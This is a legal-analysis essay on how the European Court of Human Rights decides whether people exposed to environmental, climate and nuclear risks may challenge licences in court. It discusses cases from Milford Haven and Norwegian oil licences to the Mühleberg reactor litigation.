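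In *Ivan Atanasov v. Bulgaria* (2010), by contrast, the applicant lived about one kilometre from a tailings pond (a basin for mine waste) at a disused copper mine. The authorities had permitted sludge from a water treatment plant to be used to fill the pond and reclaim the land, and he sought to have the permit annulled. The Court held that the outcome of his challenge was not directly decisive for his rights, although the Registry cites the case among those in which national law may give individuals a right to the environment.

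A challenge can also fail because it comes at the wrong stage. In *Zapletal v. the Czech Republic* (2010), a man living beside a noisy car-parts factory contested its final approval. Earlier procedures had set the conditions for running the factory, including the noise standards, and the approval only confirmed that the factory met them. The Court therefore held that the approval procedure was not directly decisive for his rights. It added that he had not shown the noise was severe enough to infringe those rights, and that the procedure could not have led to compensation.

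### Gas tankers at Milford Haven

The applicants in *Case of Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012) had a problem much closer to that of a reactor's neighbours, or of people who fear an accident with a frontier AI model. Alison Hardy and Rodney Maile lived in Milford Haven, a Welsh port where companies were building two liquefied natural gas terminals. Nobody suggested that the terminals would harm anyone in normal operation, but Hardy and Maile feared that a tanker might collide with another ship and release its cargo, which could then burn or explode.

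Responsibility for this risk was spread among several authorities. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, considered its duty complete once it had assessed shore-based activities, which did not include ships at or approaching the jetty. The coastguard agency thought that primary responsibility passed to the port authority once a tanker entered its waters. The port authority was satisfied that the tankers could operate safely, but the applicants pointed out that, unlike the HSE, it had a commercial interest in the harbour.

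The HSE had nevertheless begun to examine the question in a September 2003 report, which concluded that gas escaping from a ship at the jetty was "capable of engulfing the densely populated developments of Milford Haven" and two neighbouring towns. But the HSE had no agreed figure for how often such a release would happen, so it could not work out how significant the risk was. It described its analysis as incomplete for lack of data.

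The United Kingdom argued that Article 8, the right to respect for private life and the home, did not apply. It relied on the test from the Luxembourg steelworks case and said the probability of damage here was extremely small. The applicants replied that they could not show the level of risk because the authorities had neither assessed it properly nor told them about it.

The Court held that Article 8 applied because the "potential risks" posed by the terminals created a sufficiently close link with the applicants' private lives and homes. The Court noted that the operators had needed planning permission and a separate consent for hazardous substances, and that European Union law had required environmental impact assessments. The terminals were in the top tier of the British rules on major accidents, and guidance from the gas-shipping industry recognised the danger of fire and explosion.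 The HSE had also concluded that a gas cloud could reach the town where both applicants lived.

Most of this evidence showed only that the state regulated the terminals as dangerous, and the HSE's report tied that danger to a particular town. None of it showed that an accident was likely, and the Court did not answer the argument about probability or ask whether an accident was imminent. On this approach, the Swiss residents would probably have come within Article 8 too, because the authorities had drawn an emergency zone around their homes and given them iodine tablets. But in *Athanassoglou* the Grand Chamber had refused to accept that they had even an arguable Article 8 claim against the licence decision. A government can still rely on *Athanassoglou*, because the Court did not mention it when explaining why Article 8 applied in Milford Haven, and the Milford Haven judgment came only from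 a Chamber.

### Why Hardy and Maile still lost

Once Article 8 applied, the Court had to decide whether the United Kingdom had struck a fair balance between the applicants' interests and the public interest. In environmental cases the Court gives national authorities a wide margin of appreciation, or considerable freedom to make their own assessment. Here it looked only for a manifest error.

It found none. Several sets of rules governed the terminals, and the port authority could set conditions on when a tanker entered and how many tugs and pilots it used. Pilots had used a simulator to practise handling the tankers in different winds and tides. The developers had published long environmental statements, and the public had been able to comment. Gas-shipping experts had confirmed that, as far as they knew, the port authority had done what they would expect.

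The applicants had gone to the British courts too late to challenge the permissions, but the Court of Appeal still considered whether the risk assessment was adequate, since a serious failure might have excused the delay. The appeal judge believed that the HSE had assessed a major release from a ship moored at the jetty. When he learned that it had not, he said that this did not change his conclusion, and noted that the HSE had assessed a release on the shore, which was not obviously further from the population. The Strasbourg judges accepted that explanation.

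An expert for the applicants thought the assessment had gaps and that nobody had brought the information together in a convincing analysis. He produced his report after the British proceedings had ended. The Court said his report was one view on a question open to many opinions, and that the applicants could use it to ask the authorities to revoke the consents.

This was a lenient review. The Court was right that a state need not have measurable data on every aspect of a project before it decides. But the whole complaint rested on one aspect, a large release from a ship, and the HSE had called its own analysis of that aspect incomplete. The Court relied instead on the range of studies by others and on the port authority's assurance. It did not identify a document that supplied the missing estimate of how likely such a release was.

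The complaint about information ended similarly. The Court said that in cases about hazardous activities, the importance of public access to the conclusions of risk studies is "beyond question". The applicants had persuaded the Information Commissioner, who oversees access to official documents, to order the release of two reports, but the reports were heavily redacted. The applicants lost partly because they had not then complained to the Commissioner about the redactions.

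A general principle in paragraph 221 may be more useful to later applicants than the result. Where Article 8 applies to an environmental decision, the people affected must be able to appeal to a court if they think the authorities gave their interests too little weight. The Swiss residents wanted something very similar under Article 6. A person who can bring a catastrophic risk within Article 8, by showing what an accident would do to her home, might therefore obtain a court hearing without satisfying the "directly decisive" requirement. The Milford Haven case did not test this, because the British courts were open to anyone who sued in time, and the applicants' Article 6 complaints concerned other matters, such as the refusal of three judges to step aside.

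### Associations and nuclear waste

The applicants in *Association Burestop 55 and Others v. France* (2021) were several environmental associations opposed to Cigéo, a project to store highly radioactive, long-lived waste deep underground. They had sued the national waste agency for compensation, claiming that it had failed to give the public information that French law required. They did not have to show a danger, because the Court held that the compensation proceedings were directly decisive for the associations' own right to information and to participation in environmental decisions.

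The approach goes back to a 2006 decision about Melox, a French nuclear fuel factory. An association sought the annulment of the decree that allowed the factory to expand. French law gave the public a right to information and participation, which anyone interested could enforce individually, and the Court considered an association part of the public. The risk of an accident did not matter, because a defective consultation infringes the right to be consulted however safe the factory is.

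This route avoids the Swiss formula but leads to a narrower remedy. The associations could ask a judge whether the agency had informed the public properly, but they could not use the same right to have the judge decide whether the waste would be safe.

The Temelín association lost at this stage in the same year that the Melox association got past it, although Czech law also gave the Temelín association a right to take part in certain procedures. The outcomes may have differed because the Czech right applied only if nature would be affected, and the national courts had said it would not be. The Temelín association had also argued that its exclusion prevented it from defending its substantive rights, which made it easier to treat the case as another dispute about nuclear safety.

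### A share in a family property

In recent Turkish cases, people who live or own property near a project have had to show the Court very little for Article 6 to apply. *Case of Cangi and Others v. Türkiye* (2023) concerned another gold mine that used cyanide. Article 6 applied only to the applicants who lived or owned property nearby. The others belonged to a movement studying the effects of gold mines and described themselves as "public watchdogs". They had taken part in the same proceedings, but the mine did not affect them directly and personally.

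The same year, in *Efgan Çetin and Others v. Türkiye*, the applicants objected to a geothermal plant. According to *Environment*, the European Court of Human Rights' list of recent cases, they lived and owned an olive grove nearby and could not challenge a decision that the plant needed no impact assessment. The Court examined this as a question of access to a court, so Article 6 applied despite that decision.

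The European Court of Human Rights went a little further in *Tatlı v. Türkiye* (2026). Ali Tatlı lived in Istanbul but spent part of each year in his family's home area in Trabzon province. He objected to a dam and hydroelectric plant that the authorities had exempted from a full impact assessment. Experts consulted by the local court thought the revised project would do no permanent ecological damage, and that court dismissed his case.

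Tatlı appealed, and Turkey's Supreme Administrative Court held that he had no standing to sue. It had searched a national database and found that he neither lived nor owned property in the area. If people without such a connection could challenge projects, it said, investors would face a constant threat of litigation. In fact, Tatlı and his siblings jointly owned three properties there, but the land register still named their father, who had died in 2004.

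The Strasbourg court decided in a single paragraph that Article 6 applied. Tatlı co-owned property near the project and had argued that the plant would infringe his right to a healthy environment, so a ruling on the merits by the Turkish courts would have been directly decisive for him. He did not have to provide expert evidence that the dam was dangerous.

The Court still ruled against him, finding no violation of Article 6. The local court had expressly asked him where he lived and what he owned in the district, and his lawyer had not answered. The Turkish courts had applied their rule consistently, so he could have foreseen the consequence. The ruling shows that even where Article 6 applies, states may require a connection with the area and timely proof of it.

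### Do official findings decide the matter?

*Taşkın* and *Okyay* are the best evidence that official findings matter. The Court has good reason to rely on such findings, because when a national court has already assessed the technical evidence, the Strasbourg judges can use its conclusion and avoid the first-instance role that the dissenters in *Athanassoglou* objected to. The applicants' defeats in the Swiss cases also fit this explanation, since regulators had declared the reactors safe.

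But it does not account for *Tatlı* or *Efgan Çetin*, in which the authorities had concluded that the projects did not need a full assessment, or for *Burestop 55*, where danger was not the issue. And in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which the Court discussed in the Milford Haven judgment, Article 8 applied to the risk from a mineral extraction plant although no official document clearly stated how great the risk was. The applicant had tried to use national remedies, and an earlier accidental spill had raised the level of toxic substances nearby.

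The explanation also depends on what counts as a finding. In *Taşkın*, the national judges assessed the danger as a whole and held that the precautions were inadequate. The HSE report on Milford Haven described only what would happen if gas escaped. If describing the consequences is enough, the iodine tablets at Mühleberg should also have counted, and the explanation no longer distinguishes that case from the successful ones.

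Requiring an association to show an official finding of danger would also discourage states from looking for danger, and the association would be worse off when officials failed to look. The Environment Ministry found that fourteen procedures at Temelín had gone ahead without the required study. *Tătar* reduces this problem a little, but an applicant can hardly be expected to wait for a first accident when the feared accident is a core meltdown.

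### Does a broad national right?

A right to a healthy environment explains *Tatlı* better. The dam would change the surroundings of the applicant's property even if it never failed, so a right to those surroundings is at stake as soon as the authorities approve the project. The Swiss residents relied mainly on a right to physical integrity, which a reactor would seriously affect only through an accident. The French cases also fit this explanation, because the right to information was at stake before anyone had built the storage site.

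Rights under domestic law do not explain every outcome. *Ivan Atanasov* is one exception. The distant applicants in *Cangı* failed although they could rely on the same constitution as the successful applicants who lived closer, and the Temelín association failed despite its statutory right to participate.

Other applicants succeeded without any special environmental right. The Zanders relied on ordinary ownership of land. In *L'Erablière v. Belgium* (2009), an association challenged permission to enlarge a landfill. Article 6 applied because its founding members and officers lived nearby, where the expansion threatened to disturb their daily lives and affect the value of their homes. The decision helps with the question about house values that *Athanassoglou* left open, because it suggests that a neighbour who can show that a licence threatens her house's value has a better case than one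 who relies only on a possible accident.

The two explanations work better together. National law defines the right at stake, and the applicant must then show that the licence affects it in her case. If the right covers her surroundings, living or owning property close by is usually enough. The applicants in *Okyay* lived too far away to rely on proximity, but a court had found that the power stations were already causing harm. If the right covers only life and physical integrity, living next door is much weaker evidence when the plant is dangerous only if it fails.

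*Ivan Atanasov* remains difficult even on this view, since the applicant lived close to the pond and the work would change the pond even without an accident. The more important limit is that none of the people to whom the Court applied Article 6 because of a threat to their health, homes or land feared only an unlikely accident. Hardy and Maile did, but the Court applied Article 8 to their complaint and accepted the authorities' assessment of the risk.

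## Climate change, oil licences and the imminence requirement

A danger can be almost certain but not imminent because it is decades away. The Grand Chamber dealt with such a danger in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, its judgment of 9 April 2024 on climate change. It kept the two nuclear judgments as precedents but relaxed the imminence requirement for climate cases. An association benefited from the change, but four individual women lost for much the same reason as the neighbours of Mühleberg.

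### Switzerland reuses its old argument

More than 1,000 Swiss women of pensionable age founded the association in 2016, according to *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025). They argued that global warming threatened them more than other people, because heatwaves in 2003 and 2015 had caused many extra deaths among the elderly. The association and four members aged 75 or over asked the federal authorities to do more to cut emissions, and went to court when the authorities refused.

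The Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed their case in May 2020. It thought there was still some time to keep warming below the critical limit, and that the four women were not affected intensely enough. In its view, they were bringing an *actio popularis* and should seek a political answer. It did not decide whether the association could sue.

In Strasbourg, the Swiss government repeated the reasoning that had succeeded in the Mühleberg case. It argued that the applicants had not shown a serious and imminent threat, that the measures they wanted were unlikely to reduce Swiss emissions immediately, and that the link with their rights was therefore too tenuous and remote. The women replied that they had described concrete risks to their own health, some of which had already materialised.

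Most of the applicants' requests were for new laws or regulations. The Court held that these fell outside Article 6, which does not give anyone access to a court that can make parliament legislate. The same limit would apply to anyone relying on Article 6 to demand a new licensing law. But the applicants had also asked the authorities to carry out measures that Swiss law already required to meet an existing target of cutting emissions by 20%. The Court held that this part of the dispute could come within Article 6.

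Judge Foighel had made almost the same distinction in his Mühleberg dissent. In 2024 the Court moved further towards his view when it said that a lawsuit to enforce existing climate law is not automatically an *actio popularis* or a political matter. The applicants still had to show that the outcome was directly decisive for their rights.

### What the Court made of its earlier cases

The Court repeated the Mühleberg formula. It described the Beznau residents as people who had really wanted to contest nuclear energy itself, and did not mention their expert report. It said it had followed the same approach in later cases, such as *Zapletal* and *Ivan Atanasov*, where applicants complained essentially of a hypothetical impact.

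By contrast, the Court said, Article 6 had applied where the effects on the applicant's rights were "immediate and certain". It cited *Zander*, *Taşkın*, *L'Erablière* and *Burestop 55*, but the description fits several of these cases badly. The Licensing Board had thought the pollution in *Zander* unlikely, much of the danger in *Taşkın* was decades away, and *Burestop 55* did not depend on danger. A government could now quote the phrase to argue that a neighbour must show more than the Court required in those cases.

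Another passage is more useful to people who challenge a licence. The Court noted that most of its environmental cases had concerned permits for particular facilities. When a harmful operation cannot continue without the permit, it may often be clear that the proceedings are directly decisive for the people affected. Climate cases are more difficult because the applicants usually want a change in national policy. However, the Court was assuming that the operation is harmful and affects the applicants, which the Swiss residents had been unable to prove. It cited both nuclear judgments as contrary examples.

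### Paragraph 614

The Court then said in paragraph 614 that courts could not apply the notion of imminence to climate change without considering the specific nature of the risks, including how severe and irreversible the consequences might be. If future harms are "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" without adequate corrective action, the fact that they are not strictly imminent should not "on its own" mean that the outcome of the proceedings is not decisive.

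The degree of probability is high, though the Court gave no figure. In ordinary language, "highly probable" means clearly more likely than not, and the words in brackets describe an even stronger case. The Court contrasted these harms with "merely speculative" ones but did not address harms that are well understood but unlikely, such as a reactor accident.

The relevant probability is that of harm occurring if the authorities do not act adequately. This helps applicants, because a state cannot argue that good regulation would prevent the harm when the case is about whether its regulation is good enough. Applicants still need evidence of what would happen without better measures, and an unusually large body of research provides it for climate change.

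The words "on its own" mean that a court may no longer reject a climate case only because the harm lies in the future, but it may still reject the case if the harm does not affect the applicant closely enough or if the measure she wants would not help her.

The Court also said in paragraph 614 that proceedings may be decisive for the "alleviation or reduction" of harm, so making harm smaller can be enough. In the Mühleberg case it had apparently counted only injuries avoided. The change is an improvement, although the Court applied it only to harm that is already highly probable.

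In Strasbourg, an applicant who faces severe and irreversible harm need not show that it is near in time, but she must still show that it is highly probable. In the German decision on the Large Hadron Collider, by contrast, the severity of the harm lowered the probability needed to oblige the state to act.

### Does it apply only to climate change?

The text strongly supports that reading. Paragraph 614 begins and ends with climate change, and is in the part of the judgment on how Article 6 applies in that context. A few paragraphs earlier, the Court had said that the subject did not "at present" prompt it to revise its firmly established case-law on Article 6. A government defending a reactor licence could therefore argue that the Mühleberg formula is unchanged.

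The best argument for a wider reading is that the reasons in paragraph 614 do not depend on greenhouse gases. If a store of radioactive waste were almost certain to leak into a village's groundwater in sixty years unless somebody repaired it now, the harm would be severe and irreversible, and a court that waited until it was imminent would act too late. It would be arbitrary to give the villagers less access to a court because their danger comes from waste rather than carbon dioxide. The Court did not decide this, so the villagers could use paragraph 614 as an analogy but could not cite it as a precedent binding the state.

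The Court has already refused to extend another part of the judgment, its new rule on when associations may sue. The refusal came in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, a case about the dumping of hazardous waste in Campania. Wewerinke-Singh reports that the Court said climate change had justified the rule because it was a common concern of humankind and its burdens had to be shared between generations. Critics consider this inconsistent, since other pollution can also spread across borders and harm later generations. The rule does not concern imminence, but the refusal suggests that the Court will be slow to use its climate reasoning elsewhere.

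### Why the association succeeded and the women did not

The judges unanimously found a violation of the association's rights under Article 6. The Swiss courts had not seriously examined its claim or decided whether it had standing. The Strasbourg court was also not persuaded by their view that there was still time to prevent dangerous warming, because they had not looked closely enough at the scientific evidence.

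The Court held, by sixteen votes to one, that Article 6 did not apply to the four women. It found they had not shown that carrying out the existing measures would "alone" have had sufficiently imminent and certain effects on their individual rights. Their dispute therefore had only a tenuous connection with those rights, and the Court cited *Balmer-Schafroth* for comparison.

The Court thus required imminence again ten paragraphs after relaxing it. The two passages can be reconciled if paragraph 614 is about when the harm will happen, and the women failed because they could not show that the remedy would have helped them. On this reading, better proof of the danger would not have been enough. Switzerland is not one of the world's largest emitters, and even if it had met its 20% target, nobody could say that a particular woman in Geneva or Zurich would have suffered less in the next heatwave.

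The same objection applies to the association, because meeting the target would have done no more for its members collectively than for each of them separately. The Court avoided this result by reading "directly decisive" more broadly where a dispute has a collective dimension. In such a dispute, it said, it is enough that the association seeks to correct official acts or omissions that affect its members' civil rights. The association had to show a close connection with the people it represented, while each woman had to show what the remedy would change for her.

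The women's Article 8 complaints also failed. In climate cases, an individual counts as a victim only if she has a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection. The Court called this threshold "especially high". It found no evidence that three of the women met it, and the fourth had described her health too generally for the Court to connect it with her complaint.

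An association must instead be lawfully established or entitled to act in the country, have a dedicated purpose of defending people's human rights against climate change, and be genuinely qualified to represent those affected. It does not have to prove that any of its members would be a victim under the test for individuals. The Court justified this partly by the cost and complexity of climate litigation, and partly by the need to speak for people who will suffer later and have little political influence now.

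### Judge Eicke's objection

Judge Eicke, the only dissenter, thought that the majority had created a basis for an *actio popularis*, which it said it wanted to exclude. The Court had accepted that climate change affects everyone to some degree, and it then allowed associations to represent both their members and "other affected individuals", none of whom needed to be victims. Eicke added that under Article 34 an organisation must itself claim to be a victim, and that associations could already act as legal representatives for people who were victims.

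The majority answered that its conditions would keep out abstract complaints, because an association must represent people who face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being, and cannot complain merely that living conditions are getting worse in general. The Court also feared that if it defined victims too narrowly, even obvious government failures could affect people's rights without any of them being able to reach a court.

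These conditions help to identify serious associations, but they do not measure how closely the harm affects any one person. Eicke was right that the Court had previously required a closer connection. The fear of leaving obvious failures without a remedy is a stronger reason to accept a looser one, especially under Article 6, where the association had asked for existing law to be enforced and won only a finding that a Swiss court should have examined its claim.

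Eicke would have granted the four women access to court instead. The Swiss courts had recognised that the women had an interest worthy of protection, as the Federal Council had done for the Mühleberg residents when it accepted their objections. He also pointed out that these proceedings were the women's only way to seek a remedy for Switzerland's failure to meet its 2020 target. The majority said the association's dispute had a direct and sufficient link with its members' rights, and he saw no reason why the members themselves lacked that link.

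That last argument exposes the weakest point in the majority's reasoning. Accepting it would have given the applicants a hearing without a new rule on associations, and the interest the Swiss courts had recognised would have put some limit on who could sue. But Eicke said little about the finding that the Swiss measures alone would hardly change the women's situation, which was why they had lost. To answer it, he would have had to say openly that a small reduction in risk is enough, and then explain why the Mühleberg residents had lost.

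Eicke was more convincing about evidence. A Swiss report on climate policy ran to 297 pages, and 21 experts in six fields had reviewed the country's previous submission. Eicke doubted that the Strasbourg court could do anything comparable. The dissenters in the Beznau case had made a similar complaint. A broad right of access under Article 6 would help, because national judges would hear the experts first.

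### Ten licences in the Barents Sea

The next important climate judgment, *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), was about licences. In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth challenged them in the Norwegian courts and lost in the Supreme Court in December 2020. They then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, together with six young people who were current or former members of Young Friends of the Earth. A Chamber of the Court gave its judgment on 28 October 2025, and the judgment became final three months later.

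The main complaint was under Article 8, and the Court did not apply the "directly decisive" test. The Norwegian courts had already heard the organisations' challenge to the licences, which is the kind of hearing the Swiss residents wanted. The organisations complained that the state had not properly assessed the effects on the climate before it granted the licences.

Oil production in Norway needs approval at three stages. The authorities first open an area of the sea after a broad environmental assessment. They then license companies to explore it, which does not formally require a new assessment. A company that finds oil or gas must get a plan for development and operation approved before extracting it. The applicants wanted a full assessment before exploration, including the emissions from burning Norwegian oil and gas abroad. Norway's Supreme Court had held that this could wait until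 the final stage.

Norway argued that exploration licences were not linked closely enough to harm from climate change. The Chamber disagreed, because no company could extract oil without an exploration licence. The need for further permits did not break the chain of causation. It also did not matter that the companies had since given up all ten licences. People have a right to information about a planned activity so that they can assess and avoid the risk, and this right cannot depend on whether the risk later materialises.

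This appears far more generous than the nuclear judgments, because a reactor licence permits the dangerous activity itself, while an exploration licence permits only a search that may find nothing. But the Chamber accepted that climate change was already harming people and would do so increasingly. The uncertainty was about how much these licences would add to climate change, whereas with a reactor it is uncertain whether there will be any harm at all. The Chamber also decided the case under Article 8, under which the Court had already accepted potential risks in the Milford Haven gas case.

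The six young people's complaints still failed. Most of them described climate anxiety or grief, or said climate change had affected important choices such as whether to have children. They provided no medical certificates. Three identified as Sámi, an Indigenous people whose traditional way of life depends on a stable climate. The European Court of Human Rights recognised the threat to Sámi culture but could not conclude that these three personally suffered hardship of high intensity.

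Both organisations had standing. Young Friends of the Earth had more than 5,000 members aged 13 to 25. Greenpeace Nordic had no members in Norway, only supporters and donors, but the Chamber accepted that it defended people affected by climate change. This supports Eicke's reading of the 2024 judgment, because an organisation without members can hardly substitute for members who sue together.

### The duty to assess, and a promise to do it later

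The Chamber's statement of states' duties is the most valuable part of the judgment for future applicants. Before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity that may expose people to serious effects of climate change, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment, in good faith and using the best available science.

For oil and gas projects, the assessment must at least estimate greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad. The authorities must also examine whether the project is compatible with their national and international climate obligations. They must consult the public while all options are still open and pollution can realistically be prevented at its source.

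This duty concerns how a state makes decisions, so someone who relies on it does not have to show that a particular project will cause a disaster. A court can check whether an assessment exists and what it covers without choosing between scientific theories. But the Chamber tied the duty to protection from climate change, so calling an activity "potentially dangerous" would not be enough to extend the duty to an unrelated technology.

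The judges nevertheless found unanimously that Norway had not violated Article 8, although they agreed that the process before the 2016 decision had not been fully comprehensive. They thought Norway could still correct this at the final stage. Norway's Supreme Court had said that the authorities must refuse a production plan if climate and environmental concerns required it at the time. The government had also promised to assess emissions from burning the fuel. The EFTA Court, which interprets the European rules that bind Norway, had held that national courts must eliminate the unlawful consequences of a missing assessment.

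Norway's record was less reassuring. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions told the Court that the ministry had approved production plans without such an assessment even after the Supreme Court's judgment, and that it had only ever refused two applications. The Chamber acknowledged that several projects had apparently gone ahead without the assessment, and warned that widespread waivers could completely undermine its purpose. It nevertheless found no structural problem. The government's promise was weak evidence because it had recently done the opposite, and the Court could have asked for proof that the new practice had begun.

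The decision to wait also matters in practice, because it is harder to refuse permission to extract oil than permission to look for it. By the time a company has found oil and drawn up a production plan, it has spent money on the project and the state can expect revenue from it, though the Chamber emphasised that an exploration licence alone gives the company no legal right to approval.

The Court also rejected the applicants' other complaints, including those about discrimination, climate anxiety, Indigenous rights and access to an effective remedy (Heri and Jamali, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, 2025). The Chamber accepted that the organisations had an arguable claim to an effective remedy under Article 13, because their Article 8 complaint was admissible. It rejected the claim because the Norwegian courts had considered their arguments properly. The Beznau residents, by contrast,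 had not persuaded the Court that their Article 13 claim was arguable.

The Chamber said its approach came from the 2024 judgment, which had introduced "a new and special regime" for climate change. That description makes it harder to argue that the Grand Chamber was only clarifying rules that had always applied to every kind of future harm.

### A ban on fossil fuels, and the cases still waiting

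In late 2025, the Court declared the complaint in *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* manifestly ill-founded, so the case never reached a full examination. The applicants wanted Austria to ban the sale of fossil fuels. Hausammann (2026), in *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025*, explains that a state has little freedom over whether to set adequate climate goals but a wide choice of measures to reach them. A ban is one such measure, and Article 8 does not entitle people to demand it. The authority from which the applicants sought the ban also lacked the power to impose it.

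The difference between the Norwegian and Austrian cases matters to anyone seeking to change how a state regulates a dangerous activity. The Norwegian organisations challenged a decision to permit an activity and asked what the state had to examine first, while the Austrian applicants demanded a particular new prohibition. Both lost, but only the Norwegian case led the Court to define a duty that later applicants can use.

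Two other 2025 decisions, *Uricchio* and *De Conto*, limited cross-border claims. The applicants lived in Italy but also complained against more than thirty other states. Hausammann reports that the Court held that a state does not acquire jurisdiction over people abroad merely because its emissions affect them. It had said the same in *Duarte Agostinho* in 2024. Someone who fears a dangerous activity in a neighbouring country may therefore have no claim against that country under the Convention, even if she can prove that it would harm her.

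By the end of 2025 the Court had not accepted any individual as a victim in a climate case. *Müllner v. Austria*, which was still pending early in 2026, could change that. The applicant has a form of multiple sclerosis that impairs his movement more as the temperature rises. In *Friends of the Earth and Others v. the United Kingdom*, also pending then, one applicant had lost his home to coastal erosion. Both men can point to harm they have already suffered, so even a victory for them would do little for people who fear a future accident.

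### Distant harm and improbable harm

A danger can be "not imminent" because it is far off or because it is unlikely. Suppose that a damaged waste store has a 95% chance of poisoning a village's water in about forty years unless somebody repairs it, and almost no chance of doing so earlier. Near another village, a reactor has a constant chance of 1 in 100,000 a year of an accident that would make the village uninhabitable. That accident could happen at any time. Under the Mühleberg formula, both groups of villagers would lose because neither can show that the harm is about to happen.

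The 2024 relaxation of the imminence requirement is for distant harm that is nearly certain. If the Court extended it beyond climate change, it would help the people near the waste store, whose only difficulty is that the harm is far off. It would not help the reactor's neighbours, because an accident could happen at any time but is very unlikely during their lifetimes. Over forty years its probability is about 4 in 10,000, and the reactor would have to run for about 230,000 years before the probability reached 90%.

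Courts have a reason to treat climate change and a possible reactor accident differently. Harm that is nearly certain is a real danger however distant it is, and the court can be fairly confident that a remedy will prevent actual injuries. When harm is improbable, most people who win a safer reactor would never have been injured anyway. But, as with the collider, this is a better argument against a drastic order than against a hearing. Improbable accidents also have to be prevented in advance, and if one destroys a town, the delay before the reactor's neighbours could go to court will have been just as harmful as a delay over climate change.

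The boundary between the two groups also depends on the period a court considers. A danger with a constant 5% chance each year could happen at any moment. The chance that it will happen at least once is about 40% over a ten-year licence and about 79% over thirty years. A judge might call the danger highly probable over thirty years but not over ten, and the Court did not say how long a period to consider.

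## What national courts have done with nuclear licence challenges

Article 53 of the Convention lets states protect people better than the Convention requires, so a country may give a reactor's neighbours a court hearing even though the Strasbourg court would not require one. Switzerland has done so since 2005. Before that, four of the ten Mühleberg applicants took a second case to the Strasbourg court and lost again.

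### A second application from Mühleberg

In 1996 the operator again applied for a licence with no end date, and 1,170 people and four organisations objected. In October 1998 the Federal Council extended the licence by ten years, to the end of 2012. It refused an unlimited licence because Bernese voters had opposed the plant in the consultative ballot of 1992.

The four residents applied to the Strasbourg court in April 1999 with two expert opinions, and argued each word of the Mühleberg formula separately. They said the danger was serious because even small doses of radiation harm health, and specific because operators need considerable precautions to contain nuclear fission. They said it was imminent because an accident, especially one caused by an earthquake, was more probable than the authorities assumed, and because the plant had fallen behind international safety standards. Their physicist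 listed a fire in 1971, a filter failure in 1986 and the cracks known since 1990. He also mentioned that a temporary worker had managed to take photographs inside the plant.

On 13 September 2001 a Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights declared the application inadmissible by a majority. It noted that the Federal Council had relied on the safety inspectorate and on TÜV, a German testing body, which had written a reassuring 178-page report on the cracks. The Chamber found that the residents' personal circumstances had not materially changed since 1997, and held that the new opinions did not show a serious, specific and imminent danger.

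The residents' argument about imminence was weak, because a higher probability does not bring an accident nearer in time. But the Chamber did not explain what was wrong with the rest of their case. It recorded another physicist's specific criticism, that TÜV might have substantially underestimated the size of the cracks, but did not answer it. It also recorded the inspectorate's estimate that an earthquake had a 5 to 10 in a million chance of damaging the reactor each year, or at most about 1 in 10,000 over the ten-year licence, but did not say whether that was too low to count.

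### Swiss licences become reviewable

Switzerland's new Nuclear Energy Act took effect on 1 February 2005. A federal department now grants operating licences in place of the Federal Council, and its decisions can be appealed to the Federal Administrative Court and then to the Federal Supreme Court, the Bundesgericht. Mühleberg's operator had asked the Federal Council to lift the time limit on the plant's operating licence one week before the Act took effect. In June 2005 the Council replied that it no longer had jurisdiction.

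Under the Act, the basic decision to build a nuclear plant is political. It requires a framework licence from the Federal Council, which Parliament must approve and voters can challenge in a referendum. The operating licence, by contrast, was described by the Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) in its *Urteil vom 28. März 2013* (2013) as a pure safety permit, to which applicants are entitled if they meet the statutory conditions. Judge Foighel had drawn a similar distinction in his Mühleberg dissent.

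About 1,900 people objected when the department published the operator's request in 2008. The department lifted the time limit anyway, and 116 opponents went to court. The Federal Administrative Court held a public hearing in December 2011, the kind Mühleberg's neighbours had been asking for since 1991. In March 2012 it ruled largely in the opponents' favour. The licence would expire on 28 June 2013, and any extension request would have to include a comprehensive maintenance plan.

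The operator and the department appealed, and the Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later. It reasoned that safety problems the regulator can resolve through its continuing supervision of a plant should be dealt with there and not in the licensing procedure. Mühleberg thus received its first licence without a time limit. A commentary in a Swiss law journal, *Aufhebung der Befristung der Betriebsbewilligung für das Kernkraftwerk Mühleberg* (2014), criticised the Supreme Court for narrowing the lower court's power of review, contrary to the wording of the statute, and for then reviewing the exercise of discretion, which the law does not provide for.

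The 2001 Strasbourg decision came up only once in the preliminary part of the judgment. The opponents had reserved the right to ask for another public hearing, and the Bundesgericht replied that the hearing in the lower court was enough, whether or not Article 6 applied. Swiss law already gave the opponents access to a court, so their access no longer depended on the Strasbourg case-law.

After losing the hearing, the 116 opponents received a bill for 100,000 francs, for which they were jointly liable, according to *Unnötige Gerichtskosten*, a question to the Bern city government (Jaisli, 2014).

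### Mobile pumps and a 10,000-year flood

The Supreme Court had sent safety problems to the regulator, so it mattered whether neighbours could challenge the regulator. The court answered that question in *Urteil vom 11. April 2014* (Bundesgericht, 2014).

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, ordered every plant in the country to prove that it could withstand a flood of the kind that happens about once in 10,000 years. At Mühleberg, debris might block the intake that supplied the emergency cooling system. ENSI accepted that staff could then use mobile pumps stored on the site. Two neighbours, at least one of them in zone 1, thought this violated basic principles of nuclear safety. They asked ENSI for a formal ruling, which they could have contested in court, but ENSI refused.

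ENSI argued that a purely theoretical and remote danger could not give anyone standing, and that the relevant risk was the risk created by this one decision. The pumps would matter only if a 10,000-year flood was followed by a blocked intake, which ENSI thought could almost be ruled out.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that standing depends on how much damage a plant could do and whether the applicant lives where an accident would hit especially hard. Neighbours keep their standing even if an accident is unlikely, because their exposure to the risk is what gives them standing. The court also held that ENSI could not treat the pumps separately from the rest of the safety system, since they were one of several layers of protection meant to work together.

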